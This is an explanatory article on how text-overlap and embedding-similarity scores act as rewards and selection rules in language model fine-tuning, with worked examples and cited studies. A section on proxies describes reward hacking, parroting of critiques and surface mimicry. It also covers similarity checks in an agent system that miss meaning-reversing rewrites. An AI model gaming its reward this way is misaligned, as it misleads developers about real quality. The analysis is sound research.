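# Embedding similarity and text overlap as rewards and selection rules in language model alignment

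## What are similarity scores, and how does one become a reward?

A similarity score measures how closely one text resembles another. Researchers devised the best-known examples, BLEU and ROUGE, in the early 2000s to grade machine translation and automatic summarisation without hiring human judges for every test. Later scores compare numerical representations of the texts instead of their words. All of these scores take little compute, and developers of language models now use them in training as well as grading.

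A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it to make its answers accurate, useful and safe, a goal called alignment. The model can be described as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, so someone has to decide which outputs should become more likely. A common shortcut is to prefer outputs that resemble a *reference*, a text treated as a good answer. Developers may use this resemblance openly as the training reward, or they may use it in a data-cleaning script that nobody regards as part of the training objective.

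### Scores that count shared words

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, started from the premise that a machine translation improves as it gets closer to a professional human one. Their score counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, pₙ, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean:

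BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A plain count of matches can give bad outputs high scores, so BLEU corrects it in two ways. Against the reference "the cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" would get a perfect p₁, because all seven of its words occur in the reference. BLEU therefore credits each word at most as many times as it appears in the reference, which lowers p₁ to 2/7. A very short output, such as "of the", can also match perfectly, so BLEU applies a brevity penalty, BP. BP equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

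For summaries, Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of scores. One of them, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the output n, recall is LCS/m and precision is LCS/n. Their harmonic mean, known as F1, simplifies to

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

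Lin's general formula includes a parameter that sets the relative weight of recall and precision. The Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation series for summarisation systems, set it so that only recall counted. Two papers that both give "ROUGE-L" scores may therefore be reporting different quantities.

A programmer in a hurry may use neither and call a standard library function. Python's *difflib* computes a sequence-matching ratio:

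ratio = 2M / T

Here M is the number of matched characters (or words, or other items) and T is the total length of both texts. The function finds the longest unbroken block the two texts share, then repeats the search in the text on each side of that block. The formula has the same form as ROUGE-L F1, but because the search fixes the longest block first, it can miss matches that a full LCS search would find. On words, the ratio therefore never exceeds ROUGE-L F1. The order of the texts can also change the ratio. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. The documentation gives 0.6 as a rule-of-thumb threshold for a close match.

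### A worked example

ROUGE-L can score a contradiction of the reference higher than a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "the drug is safe for children", the output "the drug is not safe for children" contains all six reference words in order. The LCS is therefore 6, and because the output has seven words, ROUGE-L F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92. Recall alone is even higher, at a perfect 6/6. The correct paraphrase "children can take this medicine safely" shares only one word with the reference, so its F1 is 2/12, or about 0.17.

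The sequence-matching ratio, computed on characters and spaces, is 58/62, or 0.94, for the contradiction and 16/67, or 0.24, for the paraphrase. The algorithm first matches "children", which ends the reference and begins the paraphrase. On each side of that match, only one of the two texts has anything left to compare, so the "safe" inside "safely" doesn't count toward the score.

For the contradiction, BLEU's precisions are p₁ = 6/7, p₂ = 4/6 and p₃ = 2/5, but no run of four words matches, so p₄ = 0 and the product is zero. If BLEU counts only single words and pairs, the contradiction scores 0.76 and the paraphrase still scores zero.

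Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, state in a footnote that it has to agree with human judgement only on average over a test corpus, and that its scores for individual sentences will often disagree. Their example is a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia". Such errors tend to cancel out when researchers compare whole systems, because they affect all the systems alike. Training loses this protection because a filter or learning algorithm acts on the score of each single output, so the errors affect what the model learns.

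### Scores that compare embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that related texts get similar lists. In an example from *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (Breuer and Meyer, 2024), a thesis on automated grading, "cat" and "car" differ by only one letter, but an embedding model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "car". The lists usually contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers. The model learns them from large amounts of text, making the lists for two items more similar when the items often appear near one another.

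To compare two embeddings A and B, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the lists' lengths means that only direction counts. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and have cosine 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and have cosine 0. Cosine ranges from −1 to 1, though for text embeddings it mostly lies between 0 and 1. Breuer and Meyer point out that it works as a measure of meaning only if the embedding model's training prepared it for that use.

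A single embedding for a whole text blurs its details. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept one embedding for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. They wanted a score that recognises paraphrases. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore runs both texts through a language model such as BERT, which gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. Every token in the reference then finds its most similar partner in the output, by cosine similarity, and every token in the output finds its most similar partner in the reference:

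Recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best cosine match in the output

Precision = average, over the output's tokens, of the best cosine match in the reference

BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the drug example, the similarity between "medicine" and "drug" can now count toward the score, which should help the paraphrase. But the contradiction keeps most of its advantage. If each word is one token, "not" contributes only one of the seven terms in precision and none in recall. Suppose, with invented values, that the six shared words match at 0.95 and the best match for "not" scores 0.5. F1 is then about 0.92.

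Raw BERTScore values tend to fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, which subtracts the average score b of randomly paired sentences and divides the result by 1 − b. This makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking.

### How training uses a score

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of fine-tuning, uses no score. The developer supplies pairs of prompts and outputs, and the algorithm trains the model to imitate the outputs by making each one more probable. It minimises −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to output y.

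Best-of-n is applied when the model answers a prompt. It samples n outputs, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a related method, rejection sampling, which adds a training step. It generates perhaps 10 to 30 outputs per prompt, scores them and fine-tunes the model on the best ones with supervised learning. A developer can select the best output for each prompt or the best outputs across all prompts. In Lambert's five-prompt example, the second rule selects two outputs from one prompt and none from another, so it also affects which tasks the model is trained on.

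Reinforcement learning puts the score into the training step directly. The policy samples outputs, each output receives a reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of outputs in proportion to how well they did. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and grades each one against the rest of its group. The resulting quantity is the advantage, in the form that *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives:

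advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Another term in the objective penalises the policy for drifting far from its starting point. The group mean replaces the second network that older methods train to estimate the expected reward.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, four outputs that score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 receive the same advantages as four that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The tiny differences within BERTScore's narrow band can therefore affect training as much as large differences would, whether or not they correspond to any difference in quality.

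### Why selection is a reward

A pipeline that keeps the top-scoring output and then imitates it has a connection to rewards, even though it looks like plain supervised learning. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) derive this connection in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. In their method, a model writes an output, a person writes a *critique* of it, and a model produces several *refinements*, which are revised outputs that respond to the critique. The pipeline picks one refinement and fine-tunes on it.

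They begin with the distribution they would like the policy to match, in which the probability of an output x grows exponentially with its reward R(x):

p(x) ∝ exp(β × R(x))

The number β sets how sharply the distribution favours high rewards. Fitting the policy to p amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from p. Nobody can draw those samples directly, since that would mean scoring every possible text. So Scheurer and colleagues draw N refinements from a model that has read the critique, and correct for the difference by weighting each one. The exact weight would require the probability with which the procedure produced each refinement, which they cannot compute, and they assume it to be the same for all. The weight of refinement i then becomes

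wᵢ = exp(β × Rᵢ) / (sum of exp(β × Rⱼ) over all N refinements)

As β grows, the refinement with the largest reward gets a larger share of the weight. In the limit, it has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the single best sample.

The drug example shows the limit. Suppose a policy samples four outputs, and the reward R for each is its ROUGE-L F1 score against the same reference as before.

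| Sampled output | ROUGE-L F1 | GRPO advantage | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 | Weight as β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug is not safe for children | 0.92 | +1.10 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1 |
| the drug is safe for kids | 0.83 | +0.87 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| children can take this medicine safely | 0.17 | −0.78 | 0.17 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| I do not know | 0 | −1.19 | 0.14 | under 0.01 | 0 |

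GRPO raises the probability of the false sentence more than that of any other output, and selection trains the model on that sentence alone.

The assumption of equal probabilities is strong. The refinements come from a particular model, so dropping that term means the policy learns to imitate that model's outputs, with more weight on those with high R. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift targets a distribution of the same form, as Scheurer and colleagues note. They add that reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest reward, while their target is a varied set of good outputs, though this difference becomes small when β is at its limit.

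The derivation holds whatever R measures. Scheurer and colleagues asked a language model whether a refinement incorporated the critique and used the model's probability of answering yes as R. An earlier version of the method used the cosine similarity between the critique and each refinement, on the grounds that critiques often describe the ideal text. With that R, fine-tuning pushes the policy toward refinements that resemble critiques, even though the loss function contains no cosine.

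A threshold filter fits the same scheme with a blunter reward: R = 1 for an example that passes and R = 0 for one that fails. Reinforcement learning would maximise J, the probability that a fresh output from the policy passes the filter. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain that fine-tuning on the examples that passed maximises a lower bound on J. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the bound as

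J ≥ c × (average of log π(y) over the kept examples)

where c is the share of the original examples that pass. The bound rests on the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, with u standing for the probability of an output under the policy divided by its probability under the source of the data. The two sides are equal only at u = 1, when policy and source agree. If the policy generated the data itself, training begins at exactly that point, and the first update from the kept examples has the same direction as a reinforcement learning update. As the model moves away, the bound loosens and the two methods part company. A filter on human-written text starts some distance from agreement, so there the equivalence holds only as a bound from the beginning.

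Shao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing updates. They write each training method's update as a coefficient times the direction that makes an output more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every example. In rejection sampling, it is 1 for the outputs that the pipeline keeps and 0 for the rest, and in GRPO it depends on the advantage. On this account, all of these methods are direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise treats supervised fine-tuning as the special case in which every positive reward equals +1. In practice, though, GRPO lowers the probability of outputs that selection would only discard. In the table above, it would train the model away from a correct paraphrase.

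### Proxies, and what a model can do to them

A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for the quality people want. Similarity to a reference and the score from a reward model trained on human preferences are both proxies. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy without improving the quality it stands for. Lambert describes a typical case, in which the proxy keeps rising during training while real quality peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. A model that hacks its reward may also score well on new examples, because the flaw is in the proxy itself.

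Every score in this section reaches its maximum when the two texts are identical, so it is easier than usual to foresee how a model is likely to hack the reward. If the comparison text is a good answer to the prompt, a copy of it is also a good answer, and the risk comes from outputs that closely resemble it but are wrong. If the comparison text is a critique, an output that repeats the critique word for word gets a perfect score.

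*Parroting* means repeating the wording of a critique or reference instead of acting on its content. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The summary should mention the risk for infants." A refinement that acts on the comment names the risk. A refinement that parrots it reads, "This summary should mention the risk for infants," and shares far more words with the comment. *Surface mimicry* is broader. It occurs when an output resembles good answers in wording, format or topic but lacks what makes them good, as when a medical answer has an expert's measured tone and tidy headings but gives the wrong dose. Whether models trained on similarity develop either behaviour is an empirical question, since a copy can be rewarded only if the policy produces something like it.

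A similarity score is a *hidden reward* when it steers what the model learns without anyone naming it as the objective. In a GRPO run, the reward is set in the configuration file and engineers watch its curve. A selection pipeline applies the score before training starts, so the training loss measures only how well the model imitates the selected examples. A team can therefore report in good faith that it used only supervised fine-tuning. The optimization pressure is usually weaker than in reinforcement learning because selection can only choose among existing texts, but it grows when the pipeline samples more candidates per prompt or when developers repeat the cycle with the newly trained model.

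The harm a high score can do depends on which two texts the pipeline compares. The table lists the usual comparisons and, for each, the text that would win if only similarity counted. The critic in the third row is a model that writes critiques. The diversity bonus reverses the sign, so it rewards low similarity.

| Where similarity enters | The two texts compared | What would score best |
|---|---|---|
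| Data filter | A candidate training example and a trusted text, or an example already in the dataset | A copy of the trusted text; for a filter against duplicates, a text unlike everything already there |
| Choice of refinement | A refinement and the critique that prompted it | A refinement that repeats the critique |
| Critic reward | The critic's critique and a person's critique of the same output | The person's critique, word for word |
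| Policy reward | The policy's output and a reference | The reference, word for word |
| Diversity bonus | An output and other outputs from the same policy | A text unlike the others, whether or not it answers the prompt |
| Choice at answer time | One sampled output and the other samples, or a reference where one exists | The most typical sample, or the one nearest the reference |

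## What do overlap and embedding scores measure, and what do they miss?

Overlap scores measure shared wording, and embedding scores mostly measure shared topic. Good answers tend to share both with a reference, so either score can serve as a proxy for quality, though how well it works depends on how it is used.

### Three kinds of validity

A score has *system-level validity* if people judge the systems with higher average scores to be better. It has *answer-level validity* if the better of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher score. It has *validity under training* if quality keeps rising as a policy learns to raise the score. BLEU was designed only for system-level validity, but a reward needs validity under training.

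Averaging scores over many answers reduces the effect of errors on single answers. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the errors have standard deviation σ and are unrelated to one another. The average over N answers then has an error of about σ/√N, which for 1,000 answers is about σ/32. A score may therefore rank two translation systems correctly on a large test set even if it is wrong about hundreds of the sentences. This is the best defence of BLEU and ROUGE, which were built to compare systems on whole test sets.

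A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring answers has no such protection, because it favours answers whose errors raise their scores. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of an answer's lead in score is error, and the selected error grows with the number of candidates. During training, if a habit such as reusing the reference's phrases raises the score without raising quality, the policy can adopt it in every answer. The errors then all raise the score, so averaging no longer removes them. Good answer-level validity doesn't guarantee against this, because researchers measure it on existing answers and training produces new ones.

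### ROUGE as a test of correctness

Some of the most careful recent tests of ROUGE on single answers come from research on *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Researchers build detectors that predict which of a model's answers are false. To grade a detector, they need to label each answer as correct or false, and many use ROUGE-L to do this. They count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 score against a short reference passes a cutoff, often 0.3 or 0.5.

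Under this formula, a correct answer can fail because it is too long. If the reference has m words and an answer of n words contains all of them in order, F1 is 2m/(m + n), which exceeds 0.3 only if n is less than about 5.7m. Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "William Shakespeare". The answer "The playwright William Shakespeare wrote the play Hamlet around the year 1600" has twelve words and scores 4/14, or 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "William Golding" scores 0.5 and passes.

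*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L labels, at a cutoff of 0.3, with the verdicts of three human annotators on 200 answers from the model Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L labeled 96% of the false answers as false, but only 40% of the answers it labeled false were actually false, compared with 74% for a language model prompted to act as judge. The sample was chosen to include answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the 40% may not hold for ordinary answers. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the cutoff, whether or not they were true.

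A lower cutoff solves only part of the problem. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 answers by three models and searched for the cutoffs that matched those labels best. For ROUGE-L, these were between 0.03 and 0.07, roughly a tenth of the usual values. Agreement with the human labels still reached only 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. BERTScore did no better, at 0.39 to 0.49, while two human annotators reached 0.81. With the lower cutoffs, the typical ROUGE-L error was accepting a false answer rather than rejecting a correct one. At its best cutoff, ROUGE-L accepted 83 of Mistral 7B's 153 false answers.

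Short references cause some of the errors, whatever method compares the texts, because many true answers add something the reference doesn't mention. Even GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral 7B's 147 true answers when Valjakka and colleagues told it to judge them by their faithfulness to the reference. When they told it to penalise only contradictions and false details, it rejected 40. A similarity score can't apply the second instruction, because a true addition can lower it as much as a false one.

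Differences between scoring rules also make published results hard to compare. Valjakka and colleagues list detection papers that use different thresholds for accepting an answer: ROUGE-L above 0.3, ROUGE-L above 0.5, embedding similarity above 0.5 or cosine above 0.9. Against the reference "William Shakespeare", the eight-word answer "William Shakespeare wrote the play Hamlet around 1600" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.4, so it counts as correct at the 0.3 threshold but as a hallucination at 0.5. If a paper uses the recall version of ROUGE-L, the same answer scores a perfect 1, as does any longer answer that contains the name. As a reward, F1 against short references would favour brevity, while recall would never penalise extra words.

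Errors that depend on length don't cancel out in an average, so they can also change how whole systems rank. *The Illusion of Progress* graded six detectors on Mistral 7B's answers to one set of questions, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with the judge's labels. It used AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 and from third place to fifth. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, rose from fourth place to first.

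The gap shrank when the answers had the same form as the references. With five examples of the expected format in the prompt, the average AUROC of every detector tested differed between the two sets of labels by at most about 0.03 for Llama 3.1, but by up to 0.16 for Mistral 7B.

ROUGE also performs better without a cutoff. In the same paper's tests without format examples, if one answer is drawn at random from those the judge accepted and one from those it rejected, the accepted answer has the higher ROUGE score 88% of the time for Llama and 83% for Mistral. The figures for BERTScore are 77% and 73%. BLEU does worst, at 62% and 68%, although it can agree well with people's preferences between open-ended chat answers. These comparisons mix answers to different questions, so they only approximate how valid each metric is for individual answers, but they show that ROUGE scores contain useful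 information that a badly placed cutoff discards.

### What a cosine depends on

Researchers turned to embeddings because overlap scores depend on exact wording. But the cosine similarity between two embeddings depends on how the encoder, the model that produces them, scales their numbers. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that this scaling can be arbitrary in matrix factorisation, a linear method common in recommender systems. The model gives every user and item an embedding and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the products.

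Two films with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine 0. A user with embedding (6, 2) has a predicted interest of 6 + 2 = 8 in the first film and 6 − 2 = 4 in the second. If we multiply the first number of every film by 3 and divide the first number of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), the user becomes (2, 2), and the predictions are still 8 and 4. But the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first number by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine is −0.8. The predictions are the same in all three versions, so we can't tell from them which cosine is right.

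Whether training settles the question depends on the penalty that developers add to keep the numbers small. One common objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where X is the table of who used what, A and B hold the embeddings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and Bᵀ with D⁻¹Bᵀ, where D rescales the coordinates, leaves that product unchanged, so every choice of D fits equally well. In an extreme case, one choice makes every item's cosine with every other item exactly zero. Another common objective penalises the users' and the items' embeddings separately. Stretching one of them then changes the penalty, and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

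The proof covers only linear factorisation models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they don't prove it. One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine directly, as developers of many sentence encoders already do. Stretching a coordinate would then change the quantity that training optimises, so coordinates could no longer be rescaled freely as in the example. Cosine can still be a poor measure of meaning for other reasons.

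Results in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) partly support using cosine with encoders in actual use. Parupudi tested 19 similarity formulas on 19 encoders, using seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Ten of the encoders spread their embeddings fairly evenly over the available directions, and on these the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variation, and the best alternative improved the correlation by 0.055. Training on cosine usually prevents this concentration, but E5-Mistral was trained that way and still showed it.

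Word frequency also distorts cosines. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compares expert labels with cosines from the language model BERT for pairs of sentences that share a word. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts marked 54% of the pairs as using the word in the same sense, but only 25% passed a cosine cutoff tuned on the data. Zhou and colleagues still found the effect after controlling for the number of senses a word has, and they attribute it to the embeddings of common words covering a wider region than those of rare words. BERTScore relies on cosines between tokens, so as a reward it might undervalue a paraphrase in plain, common words, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

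### When every answer scores 99%

When embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions, the cosine between any two texts rises, even if the texts are unrelated. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part shared by all texts and a part specific to that text. The two parts are at right angles, and the shared part is ten times as long. If the specific parts of two texts are also at right angles to each other, the texts have only the shared part in common, but their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99.

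In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) interpret cosines of this size as agreement. They had four open models answer 11,515 recent questions from Reddit and compared each answer with a language model's summary of people's replies. The models' average cosines ranged from 99.10% to 99.51%, while BLEU-1, which counts only single-word matches, ranged from 0.57% to 7.58%. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserve the meaning of the reference summaries while changing almost all of the words.

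The cosines can't support that conclusion because the study scored no unrelated pairs, so we don't know how much lower an answer would score against the reference for a different question. The difference might be small, given the encoder. Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the token embeddings of RoBERTa-large, a language model not specifically trained for sentence similarity. Parupudi's crowded group includes a smaller RoBERTa, and *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) measured average cosines above 0.5 between random words in that family of models. Averaging over a whole text brings cosines even closer to 1, because the differences between tokens partly cancel and the shared part stays.

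The study's examples also suggest saturation. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, a model gave a reasonable answer, the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentions the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart. Yet the cosine similarity between the answer and the reference was 99.52%, higher than any of the four models' averages. A bare list of office words, beginning "Hello, thanks, please", scored 97.95% against a summary of replies about workplace vocabulary. A separate model that checks whether one text implies another classed 86% to 90% of all pairs as neutral, meaning neither implied nor contradicted.

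BERTScore does have an approximate baseline. Its rescaled version uses b, the average score of randomly paired sentences. In an example on PyPI's page *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, rescaling turns a raw F1 of 0.959 from RoBERTa-large into 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.83. The four models in the Reddit study averaged between 0.833 and 0.848, which would rescale to roughly 0.01 to 0.10. This is only an estimate because the baseline comes from other texts, but it puts the answers close to the level of random pairs.

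Scores in a narrow range can still rank texts correctly. BERTScore's developers write in a release note, reproduced by PyUp, that good and bad texts get very similar scores with RoBERTa but still come out in the right order. In the Reddit study, the list of office words scored below the fuller answers, but the Earhart answer scored almost the same as relationship advice that repeated several of its reference's points (99.53%). GRPO could magnify even a gap that small.

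### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Both kinds of score tend to miss a negation or a swapped name, because these edits change few words and keep the topic the same. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and ignores negation, so evaluation practice may have hidden the problem.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such edits mislead 29 embedding models. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph and turns it back into a sentence. In one example, it changes "need" to "don't need" in "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", while a true paraphrase reads "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". An embedding model fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original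 as the paraphrase is.

| Edit | Share of cases in which the model fails |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Adding a negation | 29% |
| Swapping roles ("the tiger bites the snake") | 21% |
| Removing a detail | 10% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 9% |

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of the original's wording the paraphrase kept. On a combined accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the model LaBSE scored 0.97 when the paraphrases kept most of the original's words and 0.54 when they reworded it freely. The best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

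Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but most of the words to restate it. In Frias's texts, the reversals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, and the full restatements about 6%. With pairs like these, 13 of 18 tests gave an AUROC of exactly 0, meaning every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement. When Frias balanced the word overlap, AUROC rose to between 0.44 and 0.82. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. Good encoders do register reversals, but differences in wording can affect the score more. Each test used at most 40 sentence pairs, so the margins of error are wide.

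Frias also audited a check in a working agent system that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original, defined as a cosine below 0.60. The check raised no alarm on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and their lowest cosine was 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave 0.9608. The check did worst at ranking rewrites when the edit weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity. No cutoff would have made the check reliable, because even one tuned on the test data gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

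Embedding models generally handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than noticing a changed number, because the embedding has to reflect which number exceeds 15. Comparing an answer with a reference that states the right figure should be easier, though Frias's results for altered quantities suggest it's still unreliable.

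Developers can train encoders to distinguish such edits, but this can make them worse at search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) added negated, reordered and spatially reversed sentences to the training data as examples of what not to match. The encoders got better at separating negations and spatial reversals, with less clear gains for word order. Their performance on unfamiliar search tasks fell by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. Ralev and colleagues suggest that a single embedding can't easily group texts by topic and also distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". MaxSim, which matches texts token by token much as BERTScore does, scored the altered sentences almost as high as identical ones. A small neural network trained on the full grid of token similarities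 separated them much better.

Frias also tried to correct for the effect of wording with a formula that combines cosine with word overlap. Frias fitted the formula on one set of texts and tested it on two others. It scored 0.750 on the first and 0.533, close to chance, on the second, which came from a separate writing session. These figures are rough because the two test sets contained only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites. But the relation between wording and meaning had shifted between them. Faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of their vocabulary with the originals in the first set, and 6% to 79% in the second. Training a policy also changes the texts being scored, with each step moving them in whatever direction raises the score.

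## What does a similarity filter on training data teach a model?

A data filter scores texts that already exist, so the model can't rewrite them to raise the score. The filter still acts as a pass-or-fail reward, because fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whatever passes. Removing near-duplicates therefore rewards variety, selecting examples close to a target set rewards resemblance to that set, and deleting examples that match a phrase list rewards the absence of those phrases. Developers also use similarity to choose prompts for reinforcement learning, for instance by using low BLEU scores to find hard prompts or patch similarity to select coding prompts.

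### Near-duplicates in wording

The best-known overlap filter comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used the language model GPT-3 to produce more fine-tuning instructions than people could cheaply write. Wang and colleagues started with a pool of 175 human-written tasks. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool and asked for new ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there was below 0.7. This process yielded 52,445 instructions, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using inputs and answers that GPT-3 had also written.

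The aim is a variety of tasks, but the rule measures variety of wording. Suppose five instructions arrive in this order:

| New instruction | Highest ROUGE-L F1 against the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the sky looks blue during the day | none yet | kept |
| What makes the daytime sky blue | 0.40 | kept |
| List three symptoms of iron deficiency in adults | 0 | kept |
| List three symptoms of iron poisoning in adults | 0.88 | dropped |
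| List three treatments for iron deficiency in adults | 0.75 | dropped |

The pool now has the same question about the sky twice and has lost two medical questions with different answers. A looser threshold of 0.85 would keep the question about treatments but still drop the one about poisoning. The result also depends on the order in which the questions arrive. If the poisoning question had come before the other two medical questions, the filter would have dropped the one about symptoms of deficiency and kept the one about treatments, whose similarity to the poisoning question is only 0.63.

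According to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a similarity cutoff of 0.7 removes about half of the generated instructions, and a cutoff of 0.85 removes about 20%.

Self-Instruct as a whole worked well for its time, raising GPT-3's average score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, though the score was itself ROUGE-L against reference answers. The main experiments don't include a run without the filter, so they don't show how much it contributed. They do suggest that the quality of the answers mattered more, and the filter compares only instructions. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer. Human ratings of the fine-tuned model almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions, whereas having a stronger model rewrite the answers improved the results by 10%.

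### Near-duplicates in meaning

An embedding filter can catch the two questions about the sky. The standard method is *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023). It computes an embedding for every document and groups the embeddings into thousands of clusters, so it only has to compare documents within the same cluster. It treats pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold as duplicates and keeps one document from each group of duplicates. NVIDIA now documents these steps as a routine part of its data-preparation software.

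Abbas and colleagues tested the method on C4, a large collection of web text, by training small language models on the documents it kept. These models predicted held-out text better than models trained on the same amount of randomly selected data. With 80% of the documents, they also matched a model trained on the 96% kept by an older filter based on wording. A single pass over the reduced data gave worse predictions than a single pass over the full data. With several passes over heavily reduced data, the models matched the full-data model using 10% to 15% less compute.

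At strict thresholds, the filter mostly removed templated web pages in which only a place or a name changed. That makes sense for advertisements, but in instruction data changing one word can change the right answer, and embeddings tend to miss such edits. The filter could therefore treat the two iron questions as duplicates, as ROUGE-L does. *CuraWeb* (2026) treats over-filtering near the boundary as a practical problem and replaces the usual fixed cutoff with a weighted vote for pairs with a cosine between 0.90 and 1.

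For instruction data, the evidence mainly shows that moderate deduplication does no harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that removing the most similar 10% to 20% of the examples did not reduce the Ling models' core abilities.

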